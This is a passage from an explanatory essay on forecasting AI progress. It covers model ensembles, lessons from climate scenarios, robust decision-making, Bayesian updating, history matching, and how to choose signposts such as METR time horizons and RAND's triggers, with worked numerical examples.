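Every run of a model has the same structure, even when the inputs change. *GATE* leaves out shortages of training data and treats all algorithmic progress as a single quantity. It also calculates investment as if one planner were trying to do what was best for everyone, whereas in reality competing companies make these decisions. Epoch acknowledges that varying the inputs cannot fully address such simplifications.

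Comparing models with different structures gives some idea of how much these simplifications matter. Climate scientists do this on a large scale through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which research groups run dozens of models with the same assumptions about future emissions. AI forecasters have done it only on a small scale. Davidson measured progress towards AGI in years, research effort and compute, then combined the results. Lifland and colleagues compared their main model with several simpler extrapolations.

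### What the spread means

An ensemble's spread shows how much the results change when people vary certain assumptions, but not the effect of the assumptions they kept fixed. In CFG's fastest scenario, for example, the compute used in the largest training run initially grows 3.5-fold a year, but Hobbs and colleagues report that it has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. None of the five scenarios therefore starts with growth as fast as the historical average.

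Epoch's limits on ρ have a similar effect. The economic studies behind its default imply values up to about −0.15, just outside the permitted range. At that value, output in the example above would rise 15-fold, twice the highest result a user can get.

The OECD's curves were too low almost immediately. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, even the accelerating rule gives a horizon of only about 4 hours for February 2026, when the paper came out. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had changed its test tasks in the meantime, which explains part of the gap but probably not most of it. The stalling scenario's figure for 2030 was also out of date by then, although progress could still stall at a higher level.

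The members of an ensemble can also share errors. Suppose that ten models each typically miss the true date by 4 years, and that r is the correlation between their errors. The typical error of their average is:

4 × √(r + (1 − r)/10)

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the average typically misses by only 1.3 years. If r is 0.5, the average typically misses by 3 years, and adding more similar models would not bring that below 2.8. The models would also differ less from one another than from the truth, so their spread would make them look more accurate than they were.

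Besides relying on the same data, AI forecasters often consult the same people, so their errors are likely to be correlated. CFG's experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland from the AI Futures Project, Davidson, and a researcher from Epoch. Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD's scenarios, also contributed to CFG's. If all of these people share a mistaken belief, comparing their scenarios won't reveal it.

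Nor is the share of runs with a certain outcome automatically its probability. Imagine an ensemble of 100 runs, half with fast compute growth and half with slow. AGI arrives by 2035 in 40 of the fast runs and five of the slow ones, or 45% of the total. A forecaster who thinks fast growth is 80% likely should weight the runs accordingly, which gives a 66% chance:

0.8 × 40/50 + 0.2 × 5/50 = 0.66

The 45% figure is a probability only for someone who thinks fast and slow growth are equally likely. Forecasters can change the weights by comparing the runs with new data, but they need starting weights first.

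### Three sources of spread in climate projections

Climate scientists have worked out where the spread in their ensembles comes from. In 2009 Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton divided the uncertainty in temperature projections into three parts. Internal variability is the natural fluctuation of the climate, such as a run of unusually warm years in the Pacific. Model uncertainty is the disagreement between models given the same emissions. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing how much greenhouse gas people will emit. If the three are independent, their variances add up to the total:

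total variance = internal + model + scenario

Hawkins and Sutton found that internal variability is the largest source of uncertainty in global temperature projections for the first few years. Disagreement between models is then the largest source for several decades, and the choice of emissions scenario is the largest by the end of the century. In a single region, internal variability stays important for longer because it doesn't average out as it does across the whole planet.

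The 2021 assessment by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows the same pattern. The table lists the assessment's best estimates of warming since the late nineteenth century, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | Low emissions | Very high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2040 | 1.5°C (1.2–1.8) | 1.6°C (1.3–1.9) |
| 2081–2100 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.4) | 4.4°C (3.3–5.7) |

The choice of emissions scenario makes almost no difference to projected warming over the next two decades, but by the end of the century the scenarios' best estimates are 2.6°C apart. Perfect climate models could shrink the bracketed range for each scenario to little more than natural variation, but they would not change the gap between scenarios.

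The gap would remain because it depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Scientists can improve their estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, since that is a fact about the world today, but they cannot measure a law that a parliament will pass in 2045. Research on politics and energy prices can suggest which choices are more likely, but people may change their plans because of the projections. If a forecast of severe warming persuades governments to cut emissions, the warming may never happen, even though the climate science was correct.

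AI forecasts contain the same three parts, but forecasters rarely separate them. In the OECD's first scenario, for example, progress may stall because current methods reach a technical limit, investors lose interest, or governments deliberately stop it. We could learn more about the technical limit from research on AI, but not much about what governments will do. Lifland and colleagues better separate technical limits from government decisions by making their forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown.

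Human choices could also affect AI forecasts much sooner than they affect climate projections. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, so a change in emissions policy is slow to affect temperatures. A government that stopped large training runs could change the date of an AI milestone within months.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Neither CFG nor the OECD team assigns probabilities to its scenarios. CFG considered it, but wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it. The OECD team, Hobbs and colleagues, says the uncertainty is too great. Climate researchers publicly debated the same choice in 2001.

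In 2000, the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without judging any of them more likely than the others. Climate models using these scenarios projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know whether 5.8°C was a remote possibility or a serious prospect. If the experts did not estimate the probabilities, he argued, less qualified people would make their own guesses, and many would treat all the scenarios as equally likely.

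Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied that a scenario describes what follows from certain social and economic assumptions. Scientists can estimate probabilities in nature from repeated measurements, but they can't repeat the twenty-first century to measure how often people choose coal. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that turning expert guesses into precise numbers would hide the real uncertainty.

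Schneider was right about what users would do. Later in 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% interval for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. That interval depended on the choice of scenarios, and including more high-emission futures could have changed it. A later scenario with very high emissions became widely known as "business as usual", although Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that it was increasingly implausible.

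An older idea supports Grübler and Nakicenovic's position. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. An insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire from records of thousands of similar houses, but an entrepreneur starting a new kind of business has no such record. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND applied a similar idea to long-term policy. They argued that under deep uncertainty, a single set of probabilities can lead planners to choose a policy that works well in the expected future but fails badly in others. It can also stall a decision, because people who want different policies have a reason to keep arguing about the probabilities.

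Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, reply that nobody can avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a government can pay $10 billion for a programme that would prevent a $100 billion loss if AI progress accelerates, and would otherwise achieve nothing. A government that wants to minimise its expected loss would fund the programme only if the chance of acceleration were above 10%. If it rejects the programme, it is acting as if the chance were lower. Stating the probability lets other people challenge it and later check whether the forecaster's probabilities tend to be right.

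The Bayesian argument shows that a decision can imply a probability, but not that the probability is accurate. Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave reasonably calibrated forecasts over 25 years, so Grübler and Nakicenovic were too pessimistic if they thought useful probabilities always require repeated experiments. AI forecasters don't have a comparable record. A probability for one of the OECD's scenarios would still be worth publishing as someone's opinion, preferably beside the opinions of people who disagree.

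Hobbs and colleagues report that the performance levels their experts expected for 2030 matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, although all of the experts considered a wide range plausible. A reader who sees only four scenarios without probabilities could easily miss that the experts did not find them equally likely.

Probabilities are also more useful for some parts of a scenario than others. Scientists can estimate the likely warming for a given level of emissions, which is how the IPCC presents its temperature ranges. An expert's 70% forecast that governments will cut emissions is less useful to those governments, because they are deciding whether to make the cuts and the forecast gives them no reason to do so.

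As with *AI 2027*, each added detail makes a story less likely to come true in full but can make it more convincing. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The invasion gave the second group a reason to imagine the suspension, and they gave higher probabilities even though their version required an additional event.

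Readers of CFG's *Hot War* ending, in which China invades Taiwan, could make the same mistake. The invasion makes a slowdown in AI easier to picture, so they may overestimate the chance that both happen. Anyone assigning probabilities to scenarios should therefore start with broad classes, such as those in which progress slows by 2030, and estimate the details separately.

### Choosing a policy without narrowing the range

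Decision-makers sometimes don't need to agree on the probabilities. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, from the British Government Office for Science, recommends using scenarios to find a course of action that can withstand a range of future conditions. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a systematic way to do this, now known as robust decision-making. It has four steps:

1. List the policies under consideration, the uncertainties, and what would count as failure.
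2. Run every policy in every future of the ensemble.
3. Find the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. Revise the policies to deal with those failures and repeat the test, then choose a policy that fails rarely.

Suppose a government wants to prepare in case AI replaces many office workers. It can wait, launch a large retraining programme now, or start a small programme and expand it if certain signposts appear. Signposts are observations, chosen in advance, that would make some futures look more likely than others, such as a sharp fall in junior hiring. The table gives invented total costs in billions of dollars, including the programme and the harm from unemployment. The number in brackets is the regret, or how much more the policy costs than the best policy for that future.

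| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 5 (0) | 40 (15) | 100 (60) |
| Large programme now | 30 (30) | 30 (25) | 32 (7) | 40 (0) |
| Small programme with signposts | 5 (5) | 8 (3) | 25 (0) | 60 (20) |

If the government counts regret above $10 billion as failure, waiting and the large programme each fail in two futures. The small programme fails only if progress accelerates, perhaps because the government cannot hire enough trainers in time. The government could add a remedy to the plan, such as training extra instructors in advance, and then test it again.

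The government can also work out how confident it would have to be to choose differently. If the other three futures are equally likely, the large programme has a lower expected cost than the small one only when the chance of acceleration is above 47%. If stalling and slowing are equally likely, and the other two futures are as well, waiting is best only when the combined chance that progress stalls or slows is at least 87%. People who disagree about AI can therefore support the same policy, as long as none of them is confident enough in one outcome to prefer a different option.

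With a real ensemble, the third step usually requires a computer to search thousands of runs for the conditions that the failures share. RAND researchers did this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in part of southern California. The agency's existing plan performed poorly mainly when the local climate became much drier, climate change reduced the supply of imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground than expected, all at the same time. Planners could discuss how to prepare for that combination without first agreeing on how likely it was.

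The method requires someone to build a model that can calculate the result of every policy in every future, and analysts and decision-makers may need months to agree on what counts as failure. A robust policy is also rarely the cheapest one for the future that actually occurs. In the example, if progress stalls, the government will have spent $5 billion on useless preparations.

Critics also point out that counting failures can bring probabilities back in unnoticed. If the government split the accelerating future into two versions with the same costs, the small programme would fail in two futures out of five, the same as the large one, even though nothing about the world had changed. Analysts can reduce this problem by reporting the conditions in which a policy fails and how probable those conditions would have to be to change the decision, instead of only the number of failures.

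Minimising worst regret also has a weakness, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options comes out best. Suppose an adviser proposes an emergency programme that costs $100 billion in the first three futures but $10 billion if progress accelerates. Nobody is likely to choose it, but it raises the small programme's regret in the accelerating future from $20 billion to $50 billion. The large programme's worst regret stays at $30 billion, so a government minimising its worst regret would switch to the large programme.

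## How new data narrows a range

The forecasts in an ensemble can span decades because nobody knows which of its assumptions are right. As new data arrive, a forecaster can give more weight to the scenarios whose predictions were more accurate. How far the range shrinks depends on how much the predictions differed and how accurate the measurements are.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

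P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posteriors add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster thinks METR's time horizon is equally likely to double every 207, 131 or 89 days. A year later, the horizon appears to have doubled 3.5 times. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, the likelihood of each scenario is proportional to:

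exp(−(3.5 − predicted doublings)² ÷ (2 × 0.7²))

This gives 0.046 for the slow scenario, 0.594 for the medium one and 0.692 for the fast one. Dividing each by their sum gives the posterior probabilities. The last column shows the same calculation with a standard deviation of 2.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Predicted doublings | Prior | Posterior, error 0.7 | Posterior, error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
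| Slow | 207 days | 1.76 | 33% | 3% | 27% |
| Medium | 131 days | 2.79 | 33% | 45% | 36% |
| Fast | 89 days | 4.10 | 33% | 52% | 37% |

With the more accurate measurement, the forecaster can nearly rule out the slow scenario but still can't tell the other two apart. The horizon takes 4.2, 2.6 or 1.8 years to grow from 12 to 2,000 hours in the three scenarios. Before the measurement, the forecaster's estimate of this time had a standard deviation of about 12 months. The more accurate measurement reduces it to under seven months, and the less accurate one only to 11.

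The real error is probably somewhere between the two. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.7 doublings wide, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings. Growth over a year is the difference between two measurements, so if both had independent errors of that size, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 doublings and the slow scenario would still have a 20% chance. The true standard deviation may be lower, since errors from using the same tasks partly cancel out. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

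Forecasters can compensate for an imprecise measurement by repeating it or by waiting. Averaging about eight independent measurements, each with an error of 2, reduces the error to 0.7. The slow and fast predictions would be 4.7 doublings apart after two years, instead of 2.3 after one. But waiting doesn't help if the horizon grows beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

The result also depends on the priors. With the smaller error, a sceptic who gave the slow scenario 80% and the others 10% each would end up with 22%, 36% and 42%. The sceptic and the first forecaster would then differ by 19 percentage points on the slow scenario, down from 47.

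### Filtering and history matching

Forecasters can apply the same idea to thousands of model runs by filtering them, keeping or reweighting each run according to how well it matches the data. The simplest filter discards every run that misses the data by more than a chosen tolerance, as the AI Futures Project did with its own model.

A tight tolerance leaves few runs. If 1% of 10,000 runs pass, 100 remain, and the lower end of the 80% interval depends on only about ten of them. A second filter that 1% of the survivors pass would leave a single run. A loose tolerance keeps more runs, but gives a run that barely passed the same weight as one that matched exactly.

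History matching is a more careful kind of filtering that researchers have used to study oil fields, the climate, galaxies and epidemics. Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, applied it to simulations of particle collisions. They separate measurement error, the gap between the observation and reality, from model discrepancy, the gap between reality and the simulation. Both affect a run's implausibility:

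implausibility = |prediction − observation| ÷ √(measurement variance + model variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Iskauskas and colleagues discard a run if its implausibility is above 3, because at least 95% of any single-peaked distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean.

In the time-horizon example, the slow scenario's implausibility is 2.5 if measurement error is 0.7 doublings and the model is perfect. That is low enough for history matching to keep the scenario, even though it has only a 3% chance under Bayes' rule. Adding a model discrepancy of 0.5 doublings reduces the implausibility to 2.0.

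*Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022) explains that a run can have a low implausibility either because it fits the data or because the uncertainty is large, so a low implausibility doesn't mean that the run is good. With several kinds of data, a run's implausibility usually has to be low for each of them. For example, an AI simulation might have to match both benchmark scores and company revenue.

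Researchers also have to choose the size of the model discrepancy. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) assumes it is zero for a COVID-19 simulation because an earlier team had matched the data. A larger value rules out fewer runs. If every run is ruled out, researchers need to reconsider both the model and their estimate of its error. *Using history matching for prior choice* (2016) also allows for simulations whose results vary between runs with the same inputs, as those of an AI forecasting model with random chip shortages would.

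Iskauskas and colleagues tested two models of how particles form, each with about 20 adjustable inputs. In each round, they used a fast statistical approximation to choose 800 promising sets of inputs for the full simulation. The remaining inputs filled about a two-thousandth of the original space in one model and less than a trillionth in the other.

These reductions are so large because they cover about 20 dimensions at once. On average, each input's range shrank to about two-thirds of its original width in the first model and a quarter in the second. Some of the surviving inputs formed two separate clusters that matched the data about equally well, so a search for a single best fit could have missed one of them.

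An ensemble of AI forecasting models could have the same problem. Past benchmark scores might fit both a model in which better algorithms drive most of the progress and one in which compute does. The two models would give similar forecasts while compute kept growing, but very different ones if it stopped.

### Averaging across models

Bayesian model averaging applies Bayes' rule to whole models. The forecaster gives each model a prior probability, calculates how probable the data were under that model across all the inputs it allows, and then combines the models' forecasts, weighting each by its model's posterior probability.

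Bayesian updating gives more weight to a model that made a specific prediction that came true. Suppose a rigid model predicted between 2.5 and 4.5 doublings and a flexible one predicted between 0 and 10, with all values in each range equally likely. A result of 3.5 was five times as probable under the rigid model, so if the two models were considered equally likely beforehand, the rigid model now has a probability of 83% and the flexible one 17%.

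If the rigid model's forecast for a milestone is 2030, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the flexible model's is 2040, with a standard deviation of 4, the combined standard deviation falls from 5.9 years to 4.5. About 70% of the remaining variance comes from the ten-year gap between the two forecasts. A forecaster who used only the rigid model would report a standard deviation of 2 years and ignore a 17% chance that the flexible model is right.

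The three methods treat errors differently:

| Method | Measurement error | Model error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple filtering | Sets the tolerance, often by judgement | Usually has no separate allowance |
| History matching | Has its own variance | Has its own variance, which researchers must estimate |
| Bayesian model averaging | Affects the likelihood of the data | Covers disagreement between the listed models, but not errors they share |

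The difference matters most when every scenario is wrong. If the horizon had doubled eight times in the year, with a measurement error of 0.7, Bayes' rule would give the fast scenario a probability above 99.99% because its prediction was the closest. But even the fast scenario's implausibility would be 5.6, so history matching would reject all three. As Iskauskas and colleagues point out, methods that calculate a posterior always return one, even when nothing fits the data acceptably.

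### What probability theory guarantees

Let T be the date of a milestone and D some data that a forecaster has not seen yet. The law of total variance is:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | D)] + Var(E[T | D])

E stands for an average over the results that the forecaster considers possible. The first term on the right is the average variance that will remain after the data arrive. The second term measures how much the data will move the expected date. It can't be negative, so the forecaster should expect the variance to fall or stay the same.

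For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that a milestone is five years away and a 5% chance that it is 25 years away. The variance is 19. The forecaster will learn next year whether progress has slowed, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 10% if the milestone is near and 80% if it is distant.

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance that the milestone is 25 years away | Variance |
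|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 86.5% | 1% | 4.6 |
| Slowdown | 13.5% | 30% | 83.4 |

The average remaining variance is 15.2, and changes in the expected date account for the other 3.8. A slowdown would make the forecast much less certain, but the forecaster considers it unlikely.

The average depends on the forecaster's own probabilities. If a slowdown really had a 60% chance, the average variance after the data would be 52, far above the original 19. The law therefore doesn't guarantee that data will reduce the variance on average when the forecaster's model is wrong.

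New data also does not guarantee a narrower 80% interval. At first, the 10th and 90th percentiles are both five years, so the interval has zero width. Finding a slowdown would widen the interval to run from five to 25 years, while the other result would leave it unchanged. The expected width therefore rises even though the expected variance falls.

Some AI forecasts have no finite variance. Laplace's rule leaves so much probability in distant centuries that the average waiting time is infinite. A forecast that includes some chance of "never" has no average date either. Forecasters can avoid this by giving the probability p that the milestone arrives by a fixed year. The variance is then p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain.

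### Testing how forecasters change their minds

Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. If a forecaster starts with the right probability p and updates it correctly, the expected sum of the squared changes in p equals the expected fall in p(1 − p).

Imagine that a milestone requires two breakthroughs. A forecaster gives the first a 60% chance and the second a 50% chance if the first succeeds, so the milestone has a 30% chance and p(1 − p) is 0.21. If the first breakthrough fails, the forecast drops from 30% to zero, a squared change of 0.09. If it succeeds, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. The average is:

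0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.29 = 0.21

If someone's probability estimate keeps moving between 30% and 60%, the sum of its squared changes keeps growing even though the person isn't becoming more certain. Someone who does this often is probably overreacting to news.

A single series of forecasts proves little about whether a forecaster updates correctly, because even a perfect forecaster sometimes gets surprising news. If a question starts at 50% and eventually has a known answer, the squared changes in a perfect forecaster's probability add up to 0.25 on average. Augenblick and Rabin show that this sum has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. Someone moving back and forth between 30% and 70% would need 13 such moves to exceed that.

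Too little movement is even harder to detect in a single series of forecasts. If a forecast rises from 50% to 100% in a hundred equal steps, its squared changes add up to only 0.0025. But the forecast could still be correct if the only thing that could have prevented the event was a rare accident that might have happened on any day and never did.

Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement across all series is at least 3. Reaching that total takes about a dozen resolved questions that started at 50%, or more if the forecaster began closer to certainty. AI forecasts that all change because of the same model release would provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

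The test also requires the forecast's variance. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected dates, however erratic, could come from a perfectly reasonable forecaster, so readers can't judge the changes from the dates alone. If the initial standard deviation is five years, the squared changes in the expected date should add up to 25 on average by the time the milestone arrives. One five-year revision would produce that total, and so would 25 one-year revisions.

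A forecaster can pass the test and still make inaccurate forecasts, because they may be updating consistently within a wrong model or may never have seen an important piece of evidence.

When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, the forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices in a large sports-betting market moved almost exactly as much as they should have, after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

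Ordinary people's expectations about their own wages did far worse. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that these expectations moved more than five times as much as the fall in uncertainty justified. The paper's simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess.

### What makes a good signpost

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signpost favours one scenario over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first scenario divided by its probability under the second, and it multiplies the odds between them:

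posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the three-scenario example, the accurate measurement has a likelihood ratio of about 15 between the fast and slow scenarios, but only 1.2 between the fast and medium ones. It therefore helps distinguish the fast scenario from the slow one, but does little to distinguish it from the medium one.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) combines an experiment with data from betting and financial markets, and finds that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI news every day sees mostly weak evidence. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, multiply the odds by only 2.6, and ten articles about the same benchmark result are not independent.

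A strong signpost does little to narrow a forecast, on average, if it almost never appears. Suppose the fast and slow scenarios are equally likely, and a forecaster can watch for one of two events. A dramatic event has a 2% chance in the fast scenario and a 0.1% chance in the slow one, so its likelihood ratio is 20. An ordinary event has a 75% chance in the fast scenario and 25% in the slow one, a ratio of 3. Checking for the ordinary event removes a quarter of the uncertainty on average, measured by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the fast scenario. Checking for the dramatic event removes less than 1%, because that event probably won't happen in either scenario.

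This expected improvement is one measure of the value of information, and it depends on what the forecaster already believes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi made only minor updates after METR's report on Anthropic because he had already expected something similar. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

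### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to find useful signposts by interviewing experts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested it on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, counting a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named earlier events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. These events formed a tree, with a new probability of extinction at each branch. The researchers turned the suggested events into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how its outcome would change their forecasts.

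They then compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were 11 times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

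Even the best questions would remove only a little of the uncertainty. The top one, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, would remove about 6% on average, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question. People may have written the popular questions because the events mattered in themselves, not as clues to extinction, which would make those questions a weak baseline.

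The answers were also rough, because the superforecasters spent no more than a minute on each question and had to predict how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues want to start checking in 2030 whether they change their minds as predicted. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative indicators and how each would affect the risk of extinction.

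The experts and superforecasters preferred different evidence, though the samples were too small to be sure why. Experts cared more about advanced capabilities and whether developers had made AI systems safe, while superforecasters wanted to see concrete harm. New evidence could therefore make both groups more certain without bringing their forecasts closer together.

The questions concern the risk of extinction, so they can't be used directly to track AI timelines, but the same method would work there too. Interviewers could ask what event would make someone move their AGI forecast from 2045 to 2030, then ask how likely that person thinks the event is.

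### Two of RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, propose two events that should make planners reconsider scenarios in which AGI is far away. The first is AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks. The second is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against letting an indicator automatically trigger a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other supposedly important thresholds without a dramatic change in policy. They think such thresholds are hard to define in advance and that people will argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. An indicator is still useful as a trigger for reassessment if it is much more likely to appear in a fast scenario than in a slow one.

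Testing the software trigger requires specifying a success rate and a deadline. The table uses METR's two success rates, 50% and 80%, with a threshold of two working weeks (80 hours) and an assumed measurement error of 0.95 doublings. The 50% calculations start from the 12 hours that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026, and the 80% calculation starts from the 3.1 hours that Anthropic's Mythos preview reached in April.

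| Version of the trigger | Slow | Medium | Fast | Likelihood ratio, fast to slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success by the end of 2026 | 11% | 41% | 85% | About 7 |
| 50% success by the end of 2027 | 75% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 1.3 |
| 80% success by the end of 2027 | 4% | 56% | 99% | About 23 |

If an 80-hour horizon at 50% success appeared by the end of 2026, it would be strong evidence for the fast scenario. Its appearance by the end of 2027 would be almost no evidence, because it would probably have appeared by then even in the slow scenario. If it had still not appeared by the end of 2027, however, the fast scenario would be very hard to defend.

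The RAND wording also leaves open whether one successful project is enough. A system with only a 5% success rate would almost certainly complete at least one of a hundred independent projects, and a company could publicise that one. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure an 80-hour horizon, so planners would need new tests or records of real projects.

Naam argues that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. If he is right, AI could pass the trigger on a benchmark long before it could manage ordinary projects of the same length.

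The research trigger is harder to assess because people disagree about what counts as automation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, with considerable uncertainty. If the overall pace doubled, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast.

A 1.8-fold speed-up could happen if AI did 44% of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old speed (1 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.8). It could also happen if AI helped people do every task 1.8 times as fast and automated none of them. METR's interviews suggest that assistance is currently much more common than fully autonomous work. The speed-up therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic is close to the 50% threshold.

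A precise definition would make the trigger much more informative. The loose version might require only that researchers use AI for more than half of their work by the end of 2027. Someone might give this a 99% chance if AGI is coming before 2030 and a 90% chance if it is coming after 2040. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, so seeing the trigger met would raise a 50% chance of the early date to just 52%.

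A strict version could require outside auditors to confirm that AI completes more than half of a company's research tasks without human help. If this confirmation has a 60% chance of coming by the deadline in the early scenario and a 5% chance in the late one, the ratio is 12, and the confirmation would raise the same 50% probability of the early scenario to 92%. If the deadline passed without it, the probability would fall from 50% to 30%. These figures are invented, but planners who adopt a trigger could write down their own in advance to make the result harder to reinterpret afterwards.

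## When new data does not narrow the range

A forecaster who applies Bayes' rule should expect new data, on average, to reduce the forecast's variance or leave it unchanged. But a particular result can widen the range or narrow it around the wrong date. It can also leave the range unchanged when people disagree about what the result measured or means.

### A surprise can widen the range

Suppose a forecaster has two models of when a milestone will arrive, both centred on 2035. A precise model has a standard deviation of 1 year, and the forecaster gives it a 90% chance of being right. A vague model, which allows for the possibility that the precise one leaves out something important, has a standard deviation of 10 years and gets the other 10%. As the two models have the same mean, the overall variance is:

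0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 10² = 10.9

Suppose a forecast combines a vague model with a more precise one, at odds of 1:9 for the vague model, and has an overall standard deviation of 3.3 years. If new evidence is 20 times as likely under the vague model, the odds rise to 20:9, a probability of 69%. The overall standard deviation then rises to 8.3 years, and the 80% interval widens from about three years to 21.

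A forecaster can be right to widen a range after surprising data if the range was narrow only because the forecaster trusted a precise model, and the surprise is a good reason to stop trusting it. Something similar happened to the AI Futures Project in 2026, when it became unsure which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder.

Surprises like this are rare by definition. The table assumes that the event had a 4% chance under the precise model and an 80% chance under the vague one.

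| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of the vague model | Standard deviation | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 12% | 69% | 8.3 years | 21 years |
| No surprise | 88% | 2% | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

The average variance after the result is 10.9, the same as before, because the evidence only helps the forecaster choose between models with the same mean. A forecast like this usually narrows a little and occasionally widens a lot. Several years of steady narrowing are therefore weak evidence that the forecaster has found the right answer.

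### Growing confident in a wrong answer

Without the vague model, the forecaster would have ignored the surprise and kept the three-year range. This is the danger of misspecification, which means that none of the forecaster's models describes the true process. More data then makes the forecaster more confident in whichever model is least wrong.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a gambler considers only two possibilities, 50% and 80%. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 50% are about 4,700 to 1, so the gambler is almost certain that the coin is fair, which is false.

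Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in general. As data accumulate, the posterior probability settles on the models that come closest to the true process. For the coin, the distance between the truth and a supposed chance of heads q is:

0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ q) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ (1 − q))

This distance, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.020 when q is 50% and 0.105 when q is 80%, so the gambler ends up believing 50%. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar result for models too flexible to describe with a fixed number of adjustable values, so flexibility helps only if it brings the model closer to the truth.

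Berk also showed that the posterior may never settle. If the coin is fair but the gambler considers only a 40% or 60% chance of heads, both possibilities are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A surplus of 20 heads gives odds of more than 3,000 to 1, and after 1,000 tosses a surplus of at least 20 heads or tails is more likely than not. The surplus eventually reverses, so the gambler becomes nearly certain of 60%, then of 40%, and so on forever. A forecaster who keeps switching between two confident positions may have the same problem.

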